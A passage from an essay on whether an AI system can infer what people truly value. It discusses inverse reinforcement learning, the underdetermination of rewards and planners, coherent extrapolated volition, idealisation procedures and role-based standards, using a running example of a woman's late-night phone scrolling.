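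These experiments concern ordinary people's judgements about brief stories, and a doctor who has known a patient for years has far more evidence. They are still a reason to be cautious about attributing a refusal to Nadia's illness rather than to Nadia. An observer may find that attribution obvious only because they think thinness is a trivial goal.

Some researchers would nevertheless give the true self a larger role in medicine. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, describe a study in which they told American participants about a character with substantial cognitive decline who would lack capacity on most traditional accounts. The character expressed a preference for or against a treatment. Most participants said others should follow this preference, and they were more likely to say so if they thought the character was still his or her true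 self. Toomey and colleagues suggest that a decision's authority might always depend on its relation to the true self, whether or not the patient has the usual cognitive abilities.

The correlation does not show which judgement came first. Participants may have decided what should happen to the patient and then described the true self to match. But most of them followed the patient's wishes, which were for treatment in some versions and against it in others. This suggests that they were not simply imposing their own views about treatment.

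Doctors could use the same variation to check their own judgements. An assessor who believes that the woman who signed the directive is the real Margo could imagine the preferences reversed, with the earlier Margo asking for every possible treatment and the present Margo calmly refusing it. If the present Margo now seems to be the real one, the assessor has probably been judging the preferences rather than the person.

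## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An assessor who imagines Margo's preferences reversed is trying to keep their own values out of the assessment. An engineer might hope to do this by replacing the assessor with a computer that infers what a person values from a record of what she does. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000.

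In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the computer learns by trial and error to earn the highest total. In chess, the score might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say they believe its largest published use is a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model weighs traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

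This works for drivers because most people choose routes that suit them fairly well. The method always needs some assumption about how well people pursue their goals. Suppose that over 100 nights Ruth scrolls at eleven on 80 and puts the phone down on 20. Under a common assumption, known as Boltzmann or noisy rationality, she chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)). Here *R*(*a*) is the reward for the action, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Her choices then give

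*R*(scroll) − *R*(stop) = ln(80/20)/β ≈ 1.39/β.

If β is 1, scrolling is worth 1.39 more to her than stopping. If β is 0.5, it is worth 2.77 more. But if β is −1, so that she tends to pick the worse option, stopping is worth 1.39 more. Her choices over the hundred nights fit all three values of β equally well.

### Planner and reward

Researchers already knew that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but some of this ambiguity disappears if they observe a person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that remains when nobody knows how rational the person is. They write a person's behaviour as

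π = *p*(*R*).

*R* is a person's reward function, and π is her policy, a complete rule for what she does in every situation. The planner *p* is whatever turns *R* into π, including all her biases and mistakes. The observer is assumed to know the whole policy already, so watching her further would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. In a less artificial case, one person perfectly maximises *R* and another perfectly minimises −*R*. The action with the highest *R* is also the action with the lowest −*R*, so the two people behave identically although they have opposite goals.

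For example, Ruth scrolls on each of seven nights when she could stop. On Sunday morning she asks for a lock on the feed instead of leaving it open. Her assistant has so far only recorded the request. Let *R* give +0.5 to stopping and to asking for the lock, and −0.5 to scrolling and to leaving the feed open. At least five explanations fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | Value of her actual week | Value of the best week |
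|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | *R* | Picks the better option on Sunday and the worse one at night | −3 | 4 |
| Leisure | −*R* | Picks the better option at night and the worse one on Sunday | 3 | 4 |
| Habit as goal | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the better option | 8 | 8 |
| No goals | 0 for everything | Produces her actual behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Self-defeat | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the worse option | −8 | 0 |

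According to the rest explanation, Ruth judges correctly on Sunday and gives in to temptation at night. According to the leisure explanation, she enjoys her nights and on Sunday asks for what she thinks a good mother should want. The two explanations give opposite accounts of both what she prefers and when she errs. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three kinds of explanation degenerate because nobody would seriously propose them to explain a person.

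Ruth cannot settle the matter by telling the assistant that she wants to stop, because saying so is also behaviour and so is already part of her policy. Her statement is an honest report under the rest explanation and another of her mistakes under the leisure explanation.

The assistant can do serious harm by choosing the wrong explanation. If it makes all eight choices for her and acts on *R*, her week is worth 4 if the rest explanation is true and −4 if the leisure explanation is. Tossing a coin for each choice gives 0 on average either way, which is 4 short of the best week and half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalises this. Whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

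Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated the harm for a video recommender. In their model, a user finishes a video with probability

exp(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²),

where Δ*R* is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ*p* is its distance from her weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. Only a match with her preferences benefits her. A system that knew everything about its users, and picked the video they were most likely to finish, got them to finish about 77 percent of the time and left them worse off by about 2.4 points. One that picked the video closest to their preferences got them to finish only 46 percent of the time, but left them about 3 points better off. Gorman and Armstrong could work out these benefits because they had decided in advance which features were preferences. A platform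 that sees only what people finish could not, because swapping Δ*R* and Δ*p* leaves the probability unchanged.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure the rest and leisure explanations are about equally simple, because adding two minus signs to a program for either one gives a program for the other. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore does little to decide between them.

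The degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation that fits Ruth's behaviour can be. Any such explanation contains enough information to reproduce her policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. If that program is a million characters long, the habit-as-goal explanation might need only a hundred more, for an instruction that gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy does.

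Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of her goals and biases would probably be longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for something, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They do not prove that it would be longer, because a proof would need a formal definition of a sensible account, and that definition would already solve most of the problem.

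This is the weakest part of their case. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. If Ruth's brain really contains something like goals and a faulty process for pursuing them, describing both may be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate a record of events. But even if the rest explanation were the simplest, the leisure explanation would be about as simple.

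The ambiguity matters because, as *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains, we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them. The rest and leisure explanations predict the same week but call for opposite kinds of help. In physics, by contrast, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that we can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions.

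Looking at how a person decides might tell us more than her behaviour does, but we would need to know what the parts of that process represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below one half, but only if we knew that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it. To do the same for Ruth, we would need a theory of which of her brain states are goals and which are errors.

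### The planner in place of the judge

Williams argues that a person's approval counts only if we have a reason to trust her capacity to judge, and that her approvals cannot supply that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can infer her values from her behaviour only if we know her planner, the process that turns her values into actions, and that we cannot infer the planner from her behaviour. Both arguments depend on a symmetry. Swapping the treated and the indoctrinated Susan left every approval in the table the same, and reversing the signs of both planner and reward leaves every action the same.

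The remedies are also alike. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. An assumption about the planner plays the role of an independent specification. If we adopted a planner because it implied that Ruth values rest, our reasoning would be as circular as choosing a judge because the judge approves of early nights.

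However, the parallel is incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that too many explanations fit the same behaviour, and the reasoning becomes circular only if someone chooses an explanation for the result it gives. Their planner also turns a fixed set of goals into actions without assessing anything, so nothing in the basic result corresponds to the convert, whose new goals came with approval of those same goals.

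An observer may also make assumptions about the person's goals instead of the planner. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such an assumption is harmless in a system that is learning what someone wants for dinner, but it is less suitable for an endorsement test, because the person's approval was supposed to show which preferences are hers.

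The planner result goes further than Williams's objection in one respect, because it implies that even Ruth's forty predictions about her work and her friends cannot test her judgement without an assumption about what she values. Nine correct answers out of twenty show poor judgement only if she was trying to be right, since someone who wanted to be wrong could produce the same record. The assumption that she was trying is a good one to use, because nobody would seriously doubt it and both sides in a dispute about her nights would accept it.

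People evidently share many such assumptions. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), 50 participants watched an imaginary agent choose between a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. The agent went to the doughnut shop more often, but most participants inferred that it preferred the café. A computer model that allowed for biased planning gave the same result. Many people would interpret Ruth's request for a lock in the same way.

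This agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational when an experimenter argues with them. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. They therefore reject the shortcut of asking a person how rational she is, because her answer would depend partly on her history and on how the question is asked.

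### What stronger assumptions buy

Suppose we assume that Ruth is noisily rational and that we know β. We still cannot recover her rewards in full. Let *h* be any function that gives each situation a number, and let γ be the weight she gives to the next moment compared with this one. If *s* is her situation and *s*′ the one that follows, we can replace her rewards with

*R*′(*s*,*a*) = *R*(*s*,*a*) + γ E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*),

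where E is the expected value, and she will behave exactly as before. In effect, the new rewards pay her a bonus when she enters a situation and take it back when she leaves. With γ = 1 and a bonus of 3 for being asleep, she gains 3 by putting the phone down and loses 3 when she wakes. An observer therefore cannot tell whether she loves falling asleep and hates waking up, or is indifferent to both.

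*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, only these changes to the rewards, and changes to rewards for things that never happen, leave behaviour the same.

The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. If Ruth develops insomnia, putting the phone down no longer brings sleep. The altered rewards still give her 3 points for putting it down, and nothing later subtracts them, so they now predict different behaviour from the original rewards.

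Observing Ruth under two sufficiently different sets of circumstances can resolve this ambiguity, though not the one about the planner. Another remedy is to fix the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction that set the value of quitting the series at zero and used that to infer the value of reading on. This may be good enough for a publisher deciding which episodes to charge for. But when Ruth quits, she goes to sleep, and how much she values sleep is part of what the assistant needs to find out. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

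*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that, in certain competitive games, an observer who does not know exactly how rational the players are can infer their rationality and rewards together, but only by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. In the example of Ruth's hundred nights, a gap of 1.39 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 0.69 with β = 2, so an observer cannot tell from her choices whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses carefully. The relative importance of different features is easier to recover than their absolute size.

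*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a person who is slightly mistaken about her goal. A system can still learn rewards that let it perform about as well in new settings as she would. But she must behave as if she were pursuing a goal close to her real one, and Ruth's goals are opposite under the rest and leisure explanations. The result also excludes perfectly consistent people. If Ruth scrolled every night, the difference in reward between scrolling and stopping could be 2 or 200.

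Other researchers assume that the planner has a specific weakness. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) divides the user in two, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, but assumes that the impulsive part alone determines how long a session lasts, while a fully rational part decides whether to start one. On this assumption, the three hours Ruth spends scrolling are not evidence of what she values, but her decision to open the app every night shows that she expects it to be worthwhile. If she opens the app compulsively, that inference is wrong.

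According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own. The reward function therefore may not reveal that the model was wrong.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the connection between rewards and behaviour from examples instead of assuming a planner. It can handle behaviour with any kind of flaw, but it needs examples in which the rewards are already known. That is possible for a task such as stacking blocks, where the experimenter sets the goal. For Ruth's evenings, someone would first have to find people like her whose real values were beyond dispute.

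*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic, because people value many things as means to others. Someone who values not having flu has a reason to value a vaccination, even if nobody has seen her choose one. If Ruth values being alert with her children, the assistant can infer that she has a reason to value sleep without observing how she spends her nights. This is a useful way to extend what we already know about a person's values, but it does not show whether sleep matters more to Ruth than her only free hours, and it has to start from values that someone has identified correctly.

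All these methods also assume that a reward function exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this assumption is a normative commitment, citing Isaiah Berlin's view that human values conflict. If Ruth has no settled rate at which she would trade a free hour for a good morning, any number the assistant computes for the difference will be too precise.

### A person who is still learning

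People often choose badly because they have not yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. In the paper's model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and tries to infer the true reward function.

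They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose however she likes as long as her mistakes become rare enough. Her regret after *T* rounds is the total she would have earned by taking the best action every time, minus what she actually earned, and it must grow more slowly than *T*. For example, if her regret is at most √*T*, she loses an average of at most 0.1 per round over 100 rounds and at most 0.01 over 10,000.

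A Boltzmann learner is more likely to choose options she currently estimates to be more rewarding, and her estimates approach the true rewards at a specified rate. The predictor's success depends on the kind of learner and on what the predictor is meant to recover.

| Learner | The best action | How often a noisily rational person would choose each action | The reward for every action |
|---|---|---|---|
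| No-regret | Guaranteed | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| Boltzmann | Conjectured | Conjectured | Guaranteed once she has tried every action |

The guarantee for the no-regret learner comes from a simple predictor that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she did last time and 0 to everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her regret is at most *f*(*T*), then acting on these predictions loses at most 1 + *f*(*T*) in total. When there are several situations, the predictor does the same in each, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus *f*(*T*).

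For Ruth, this method produces the habit-as-goal explanation, one of the degenerate ones. The method performs well here because a no-regret learner ends up doing nearly as well as possible, so copying her does little harm. The assumption about learning guarantees this result, which provides no information about why she acts.

The impossibility result uses a learner who always does the same thing. Suppose Ruth scrolls every night. Scrolling might be worth 1 to her and stopping 0, or both might be worth 0.5, and she has no regret in either case. The Euclidean distance between these two reward functions is about 0.71, so any single guess must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. Watching her for another year would not help, so an assistant could know that scrolling was best for her without knowing whether she would mind if it closed the app.

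A Boltzmann learner is more informative because she takes each action at least some of the time. The predictor estimates rewards from how often she chooses each one. With 80 nights of scrolling, 20 of stopping and β = 1, the estimated rewards are +0.69 for scrolling and −0.69 for stopping, if we require them to add up to zero. If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than √*T*, the predictor's average error also tends to zero, though the bound is weak for actions she rarely takes. The model has a built-in assumption that she favours what seems better to her, because it does not allow β to be negative.

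### Whether a rate of learning is an independent specification

An assumption about how fast Ruth learns is neutral, because it does not mention what she ought to end up preferring, but it is also decisive, because it rules out anyone who keeps picking the worse option indefinitely. Suppose her total regret after *T* nights is at most √*T*. Over 1,000 nights that is about 32, so if she has scrolled every night, scrolling can be worse for her than stopping by at most about 0.03 a night on average.

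We should be suspicious of this conclusion because the assumption rules out in advance that Ruth has a lasting compulsion, which is a mistake that people do not learn to correct. Mill faced a similar problem with people who settled for the lower pleasures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality does not capture the limits of human reasoning, and leave more realistic learners for future work.

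We could still test the assumption on people. Researchers might pay Ruth to choose repeatedly between two options with hidden payoffs, and measure how quickly her losses shrank. If she lost £8 over the first fifty choices and £3 over the next fifty, they could estimate how quickly she learned, and compare her results at 10 a.m. with those at 1 a.m. They would have to state the rate beforehand, because no finite experiment could refute the bare claim that her regret grows more slowly than *T*, since she might always start learning later. They would also have to assume that she wanted the money, which few people would dispute.

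It is harder to show that she learns about her evenings as quickly as she learns about cash prizes. To measure her regret over the feed, researchers would need to know what the evenings were really worth to her. There is reason to expect her to learn more slowly, because the effects of a late night appear the next day, mixed up with everything else that makes her tired.

As a partial test, Ruth could predict each night for two months how alert she would feel at three the next afternoon, then record how she actually felt. If her predictions did not improve, the assistant would have good reason to doubt that she was learning how late nights affected her. If they did improve and she still scrolled every night, the assumption would imply that scrolling was right for her. But she might also have kept asking for the lock every Sunday, with the same knowledge of her nights, and the assumption would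 then imply that asking for the lock was right for her too.

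## Proposals for extrapolating human preferences

Ruth scrolls every night and asks for the lock every Sunday, and her behaviour doesn't show which of these reflects her values. A system might instead work out what she would want if she knew more or reasoned better. Any plan for this must specify whom to idealise, by what steps, and who approves them. If Ruth's own approval guides the steps, the plan depends on her capacity to judge, and the circularity objection may apply.

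### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a goal for an AI system far more capable than people. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To find a person's volition, the system needs a procedure that predicts, from a model of their mind, what an improved version of them would want.

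Coherent extrapolated volition applies such a procedure to everyone alive. The system predicts what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
- They were "more the people we wished we were". If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the system models a less hateful Fred, finds that he would be horrified, and disregards the decision.
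- They had "grown up farther together", so that the prediction includes how they would influence one another.

The system acts only where the resulting wishes agree. It considers how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent. If people's wishes turn out too chaotic to predict, the system should stop rather than guess.

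The computer carries out these steps in a model, so no actual person approves each step. The proposal refers to people's approval in the third condition and in a further clause, which says that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Under this clause, the system counts only the desires a person would want it to count. It must determine whether Fred wants his hatred included before it can determine what Fred wants.

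### Whether a starting point breaks the circle

The clause does not specify which Fred the system should ask. If the system asks the present Fred, it relies on the judgement it was supposed to improve. If it asks the improved Fred, it must already have decided which desires to include, because that decision determines who the improved Fred is.

Let *r* be a rule for extrapolating Ruth, and let *F*(*r*) be the rule she would choose after the system had extrapolated her by *r*. The clause requires a rule that would choose itself:

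*r* = *F*(*r*).

More than one rule may pass this test. A rule that discounts what Ruth wants when she is tired could produce a Ruth who approves of discounting it, and a rule that discounts her Sunday guilt could produce a Ruth who is glad to be rid of the guilt. In each case, the resulting Ruth would endorse the rule that produced her, just as the treated Susan and the indoctrinated Susan each approved of herself.

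Yudkowsky recognized the circularity problem. He wrote that nobody can ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier", because the invented word has no existing meaning to start from. But we can start with a person as she is now and ask how she would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting person to define it again, and repeat this until the answer stops changing.

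This does remove the circular definition, because each round has a definite input. The first two conditions are also fairly neutral about what she should prefer. However, the starting point may determine where the process ends. Suppose a rule gives weight *w* to Ruth's Sunday judgement and 1 − *w* to her night-time judgement, and that the Ruth it produces would choose the new weight

*F*(*w*) = 3*w*² − 2*w*³.

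This invented formula represents someone who wants to give even more weight to the side of herself she already favours. If *w* starts at 0.6, the next weights are about 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, and they approach 1. If *w* starts at 0.4, the next weights are about 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20, and they approach 0. Both sequences approach a steady state that Ruth approves of, but in one of those states her Sunday judgement has no weight.

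Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions may lead to different self-consistent results, and that the programmers must choose which one to start from. He hopes one result will stand out as best, but he would accept any of several that gave people a good place to live. This is reasonable if all the likely results are good, but somebody has to judge whether they are.

Yudkowsky considers a safeguard, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge could catch a disastrous programming error, but if a change in values horrified her, it is less clear what that would show. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

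The plan also has to deal with people who are unable to judge. Yudkowsky worries that if the system extrapolated infants and people with Alzheimer's disease individually, they might not want what most people would regard as rescue. He suggests that humanity might later define a range of acceptable starting minds and require everyone else to grow into it, as a six-year-old grows into an adult. This range would amount to a description of the capacity to judge, but Yudkowsky leaves it to the extrapolated majority to define, so the process has to begin without that description.

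### A fair procedure or a guide to values

Yudkowsky answers much of this well by saying that he never meant the result to have moral authority. He calls his proposal a starting procedure that humanity could replace, and says he adopted it so that programmers would not impose their own values on everyone else. Arbital's later reference page, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, similarly asks what a programmer could do that would be "minimally jerky".

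On this defence, the plan mainly addresses who may decide for whom. Including everyone can be fair even if nobody can certify anyone's judgement. Yudkowsky imagines cautious terrorists building such a system who ask what they would advise an atheist doing the same. They would tell him not to trust his present self and to include everybody. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which criticises the whole framing as unhelpful, presents the story as one in which the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky himself concludes only that he does not know whether they would have anything to fight over.

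Treating people fairly does not ensure a good result. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that some people are sadists or sociopaths, and think it far from obvious that AI should follow human preferences at all. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 percent of people were selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent.

*Position* objects that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", because its only standard of correctness is what people would want. The paper would add minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override. Accuracy and competence fit easily with the proposal, since a system needs both to work out what people would want if they knew more, and observers can check them today. Requiring honesty would change the proposal more. Yudkowsky's version would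 permit a kindly deception if the system predicted that idealised people would welcome it, but the honesty requirement would forbid it.

Many people would prefer the floor, but its designers would then be overruling the extrapolated judge on a disputed value. Yudkowsky refused to do this. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

Other critics doubt that extrapolation has an endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to treating a hypothetical agreement as truer than the messy values people express now. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should help people flourish, but doesn't assume that this leads to one coherent result. Yudkowsky could answer that his system is supposed to stop if people's wishes do not cohere. Stopping would protect people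 from a false answer, but it would leave the system with nothing to act on.

### Carlsmith's choice of procedures

In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, criticises the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some idealising procedure. Enoch's comparison with the watch applies to this view, because if Ruth's idealised attitudes make things good for her, there is no separate answer for a procedure to get right.

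There are many possible procedures for extrapolating Ruth's preferences. We could give her complete information, let her think for a thousand years, have many copies of her debate and vote, or remove the desires she wishes she did not have. These procedures could give different answers. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that reflect light in patterns the present Carlsmith cannot understand. This version tells him that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake by comparison. He can't tell whether it sees something precious that he is missing or has become alien to him.

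A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may think of it as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. Full information seems to require reading the novel, and her idealised self's values may depend on whether she does. The order in which she reads other things could matter too.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. The first is to choose one without regard to the person's own attitudes. Full information is the strongest candidate, but two well-informed verdicts can still conflict, as they can in the full-information theories of Brandt and Railton. We could also require the idealised Ruth to be calm or empathetic, or to settle her conflicts by a certain voting rule. But each requirement favours some values over others, and is arbitrary without a justification.

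We could instead use the procedure Ruth now favours, which would be justified by values she already holds. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about her evenings. A group that disagrees about how to vote can't settle the matter by voting, because it would first have to agree on how to hold that vote. It is also unclear why her opinions about procedures should govern all her other values, or why they should be immune from correction. Someone might favour a procedure that fixes her beliefs early, and so never find out that they are false.

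The remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose once idealised, but this is circular again, because idealising her already requires a procedure. Carlsmith objects that brainwashing can make people approve of having been brainwashed, much as Williams objected in the case of the convert.

We must therefore choose between a procedure that is arbitrary from Ruth's point of view and one that relies on the values it was supposed to examine. The second seems better to me than Carlsmith's objections might suggest, as long as every part of it can be revised later.

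Ruth could take it as a reason to reject a procedure if it implied that she should stop caring about her children, but she might accept the correction if it implied that she cares too much about a colleague's opinion. People normally reflect this way, although two people who began with the same conflicts could resolve them differently.

The procedures may also agree more often than these examples suggest. Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Almost all idealised versions of Ruth would reject scrolling so much that she lost her job, though they might disagree about an hour of videos before bed.

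Some people go further and recommend that Ruth act as if the procedures will agree. They argue that she gains by deferring to the procedures if they do agree, and loses nothing if they don't, because then no answer was correct. One reader of the essay replied that people with firm convictions do have something to lose. If Ruth is sure that her children matter to her, she would be risking that commitment on the output of a procedure that there is no special reason to think is right.

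Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best treated as advisers. A person has to choose which of them to listen to, and that choice partly creates her values. Ruth can make the choice herself, but an assistant that chose her advisers would be partly deciding her values for her.

### Small steps

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already tried to make idealisation precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He set out a goal of the kind Nick Bostrom calls indirect, in which designers specify a process for finding values instead of listing them. He believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

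In reply to Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that idealisation does not work as a definition of goodness, but defended it as a rule of thumb. In his view, people need not pick a final procedure now. They can make a small improvement that they trust, such as removing an urgent danger, and let their improved selves decide on the next one. Because each version of the person approves the next, the process relies on her own judgement at every step.

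When each version of a person approves only the next one, their approvals can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose Ruth has ten free hours a week and spends nine of them with her children. She will accept a change that makes her calmer or more capable, as long as it reduces her time with them by no more than two hours. Each later version of Ruth applies the same test to the next change, so four accepted changes could reduce the nine hours to one.

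| Version | What the step improves | Hours for her children | Previous Ruth approves | First Ruth approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth 0 | – | 9 | – | – |
| Ruth 1 | She sleeps well and worries less | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth 2 | She no longer feels guilty when she says no | 5 | Yes | No |
| Ruth 3 | She can work alone for days without missing anyone | 3 | Yes | No |
| Ruth 4 | She is never lonely | 1 | Yes | No |

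Ruth approves each step, but the first Ruth would be appalled by the last. Ruth 4 might say that she used to be anxious and has recovered. The chain of approvals doesn't show whether she is right, and testing her abilities may not help, since all five versions could predict the next day equally well.

We could give the first Ruth a veto over every later version. The process would then stop at Ruth 1, which seems right in this case. But the same veto would have let a slaveholder in 1800 block every later version of himself who opposed slavery.

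The result is stranger if each Ruth is told where her choice will lead. Ruth 3 would still become Ruth 4. Ruth 2 would refuse to become Ruth 3, because she knows she would end up as Ruth 4, who gives the children four fewer hours than she does. Ruth 1 could then safely become Ruth 2, because Ruth 2 would go no further. Ruth 0 foresees that Ruth 1 would become Ruth 2, so she refuses even the first step, although she would like to be Ruth 1. She misses out on the better sleep because she can't make Ruth 1 stop there.

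Ruth's example does not refute Christiano's claim, which is modest. He wrote that small steps lose much of their value once people have fixed the most obvious problems, and that even simple steps involve value judgements. He also warned that early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, as happens to Ruth. The method works best for changes like her first, which both the earlier and the later self can recognise as a repair.

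Yudkowsky's idea of "distance" offers a practical limit on extrapolation. The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the extrapolation once someone explained it, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He thought that people helping their friends should go only as far as the friends would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too inclined to interfere. The same limit would suit Ruth's assistant, which could then tell her that she has misread the clock but could not act on the wishes of Ruth 4.

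### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against using preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is information about what matters to someone rather than what a system should ultimately serve. A person may also have no complete ranking of her options, in which case no single score can represent what she wants.

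Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that extrapolation can help when people lack facts or have not thought enough. But people also change by drifting, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones, so a rule that favours informed preferences does not determine which to follow. They also find it far from clear how anyone could put coherent extrapolated volition into practice.

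One proposal is that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. Developers already do something like this when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers. Someone who picks the less harmful of two answers is applying a standard of harmlessness, and may not be reporting what she would want for herself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument, and adds that the trained model optimises for preferences recorded at one time, while its users keep changing.

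For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user values, helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and respects other people's interests. It could show Ruth that her Sunday and night-time verdicts conflict and leave the choice to her.

This makes the endorsement test much less important, because the assistant can behave well without knowing which preference is truly Ruth's. For example, a standard might require any lock she sets on her phone to stay on for ten minutes after she asks to remove it. That rule specifies who may do what with the phone but not what she values.

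In the ideal that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, a good assistant lets the user's values change through "normatively acceptable" reflection and exploration, and avoids manipulating her. Someone must still judge which influences are acceptable and which are manipulative, and they acknowledge that it is not obvious how to do this.

Pattison, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defends alignment with preferences against this kind of criticism. He argues that its local trade-offs and constant updating are strengths in a complex world, and that people can reduce obvious harms without first describing an ideal. This is plausible for many faults. For example, Ruth's assistant should stop sending her messages about good mothers, whatever the right account of manipulation is. But when her two verdicts conflict, people may disagree about which outcome is the harmful one.

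### Who negotiates the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by AI systems to negotiate the standards for those systems. Their approach is broadly contractualist, meaning that the standards get their authority from fair agreement among people with different values. This avoids ranking everyone's preferences on one scale. People may also find it easier to agree on a rule for locks than on the value of leisure.

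Fairness then has to do much of the work that good judgement did in the endorsement test. Suppose users and a platform are negotiating how long a lock should stay on after a user asks to remove it, up to 60 minutes. Each minute is worth 1 to the users and costs the platform 1 out of a profit of 60. A standard bargaining rule, due to the mathematician John Nash, chooses the delay *d* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If regulators would ban the feed without a deal, both sides start from zero. The product is

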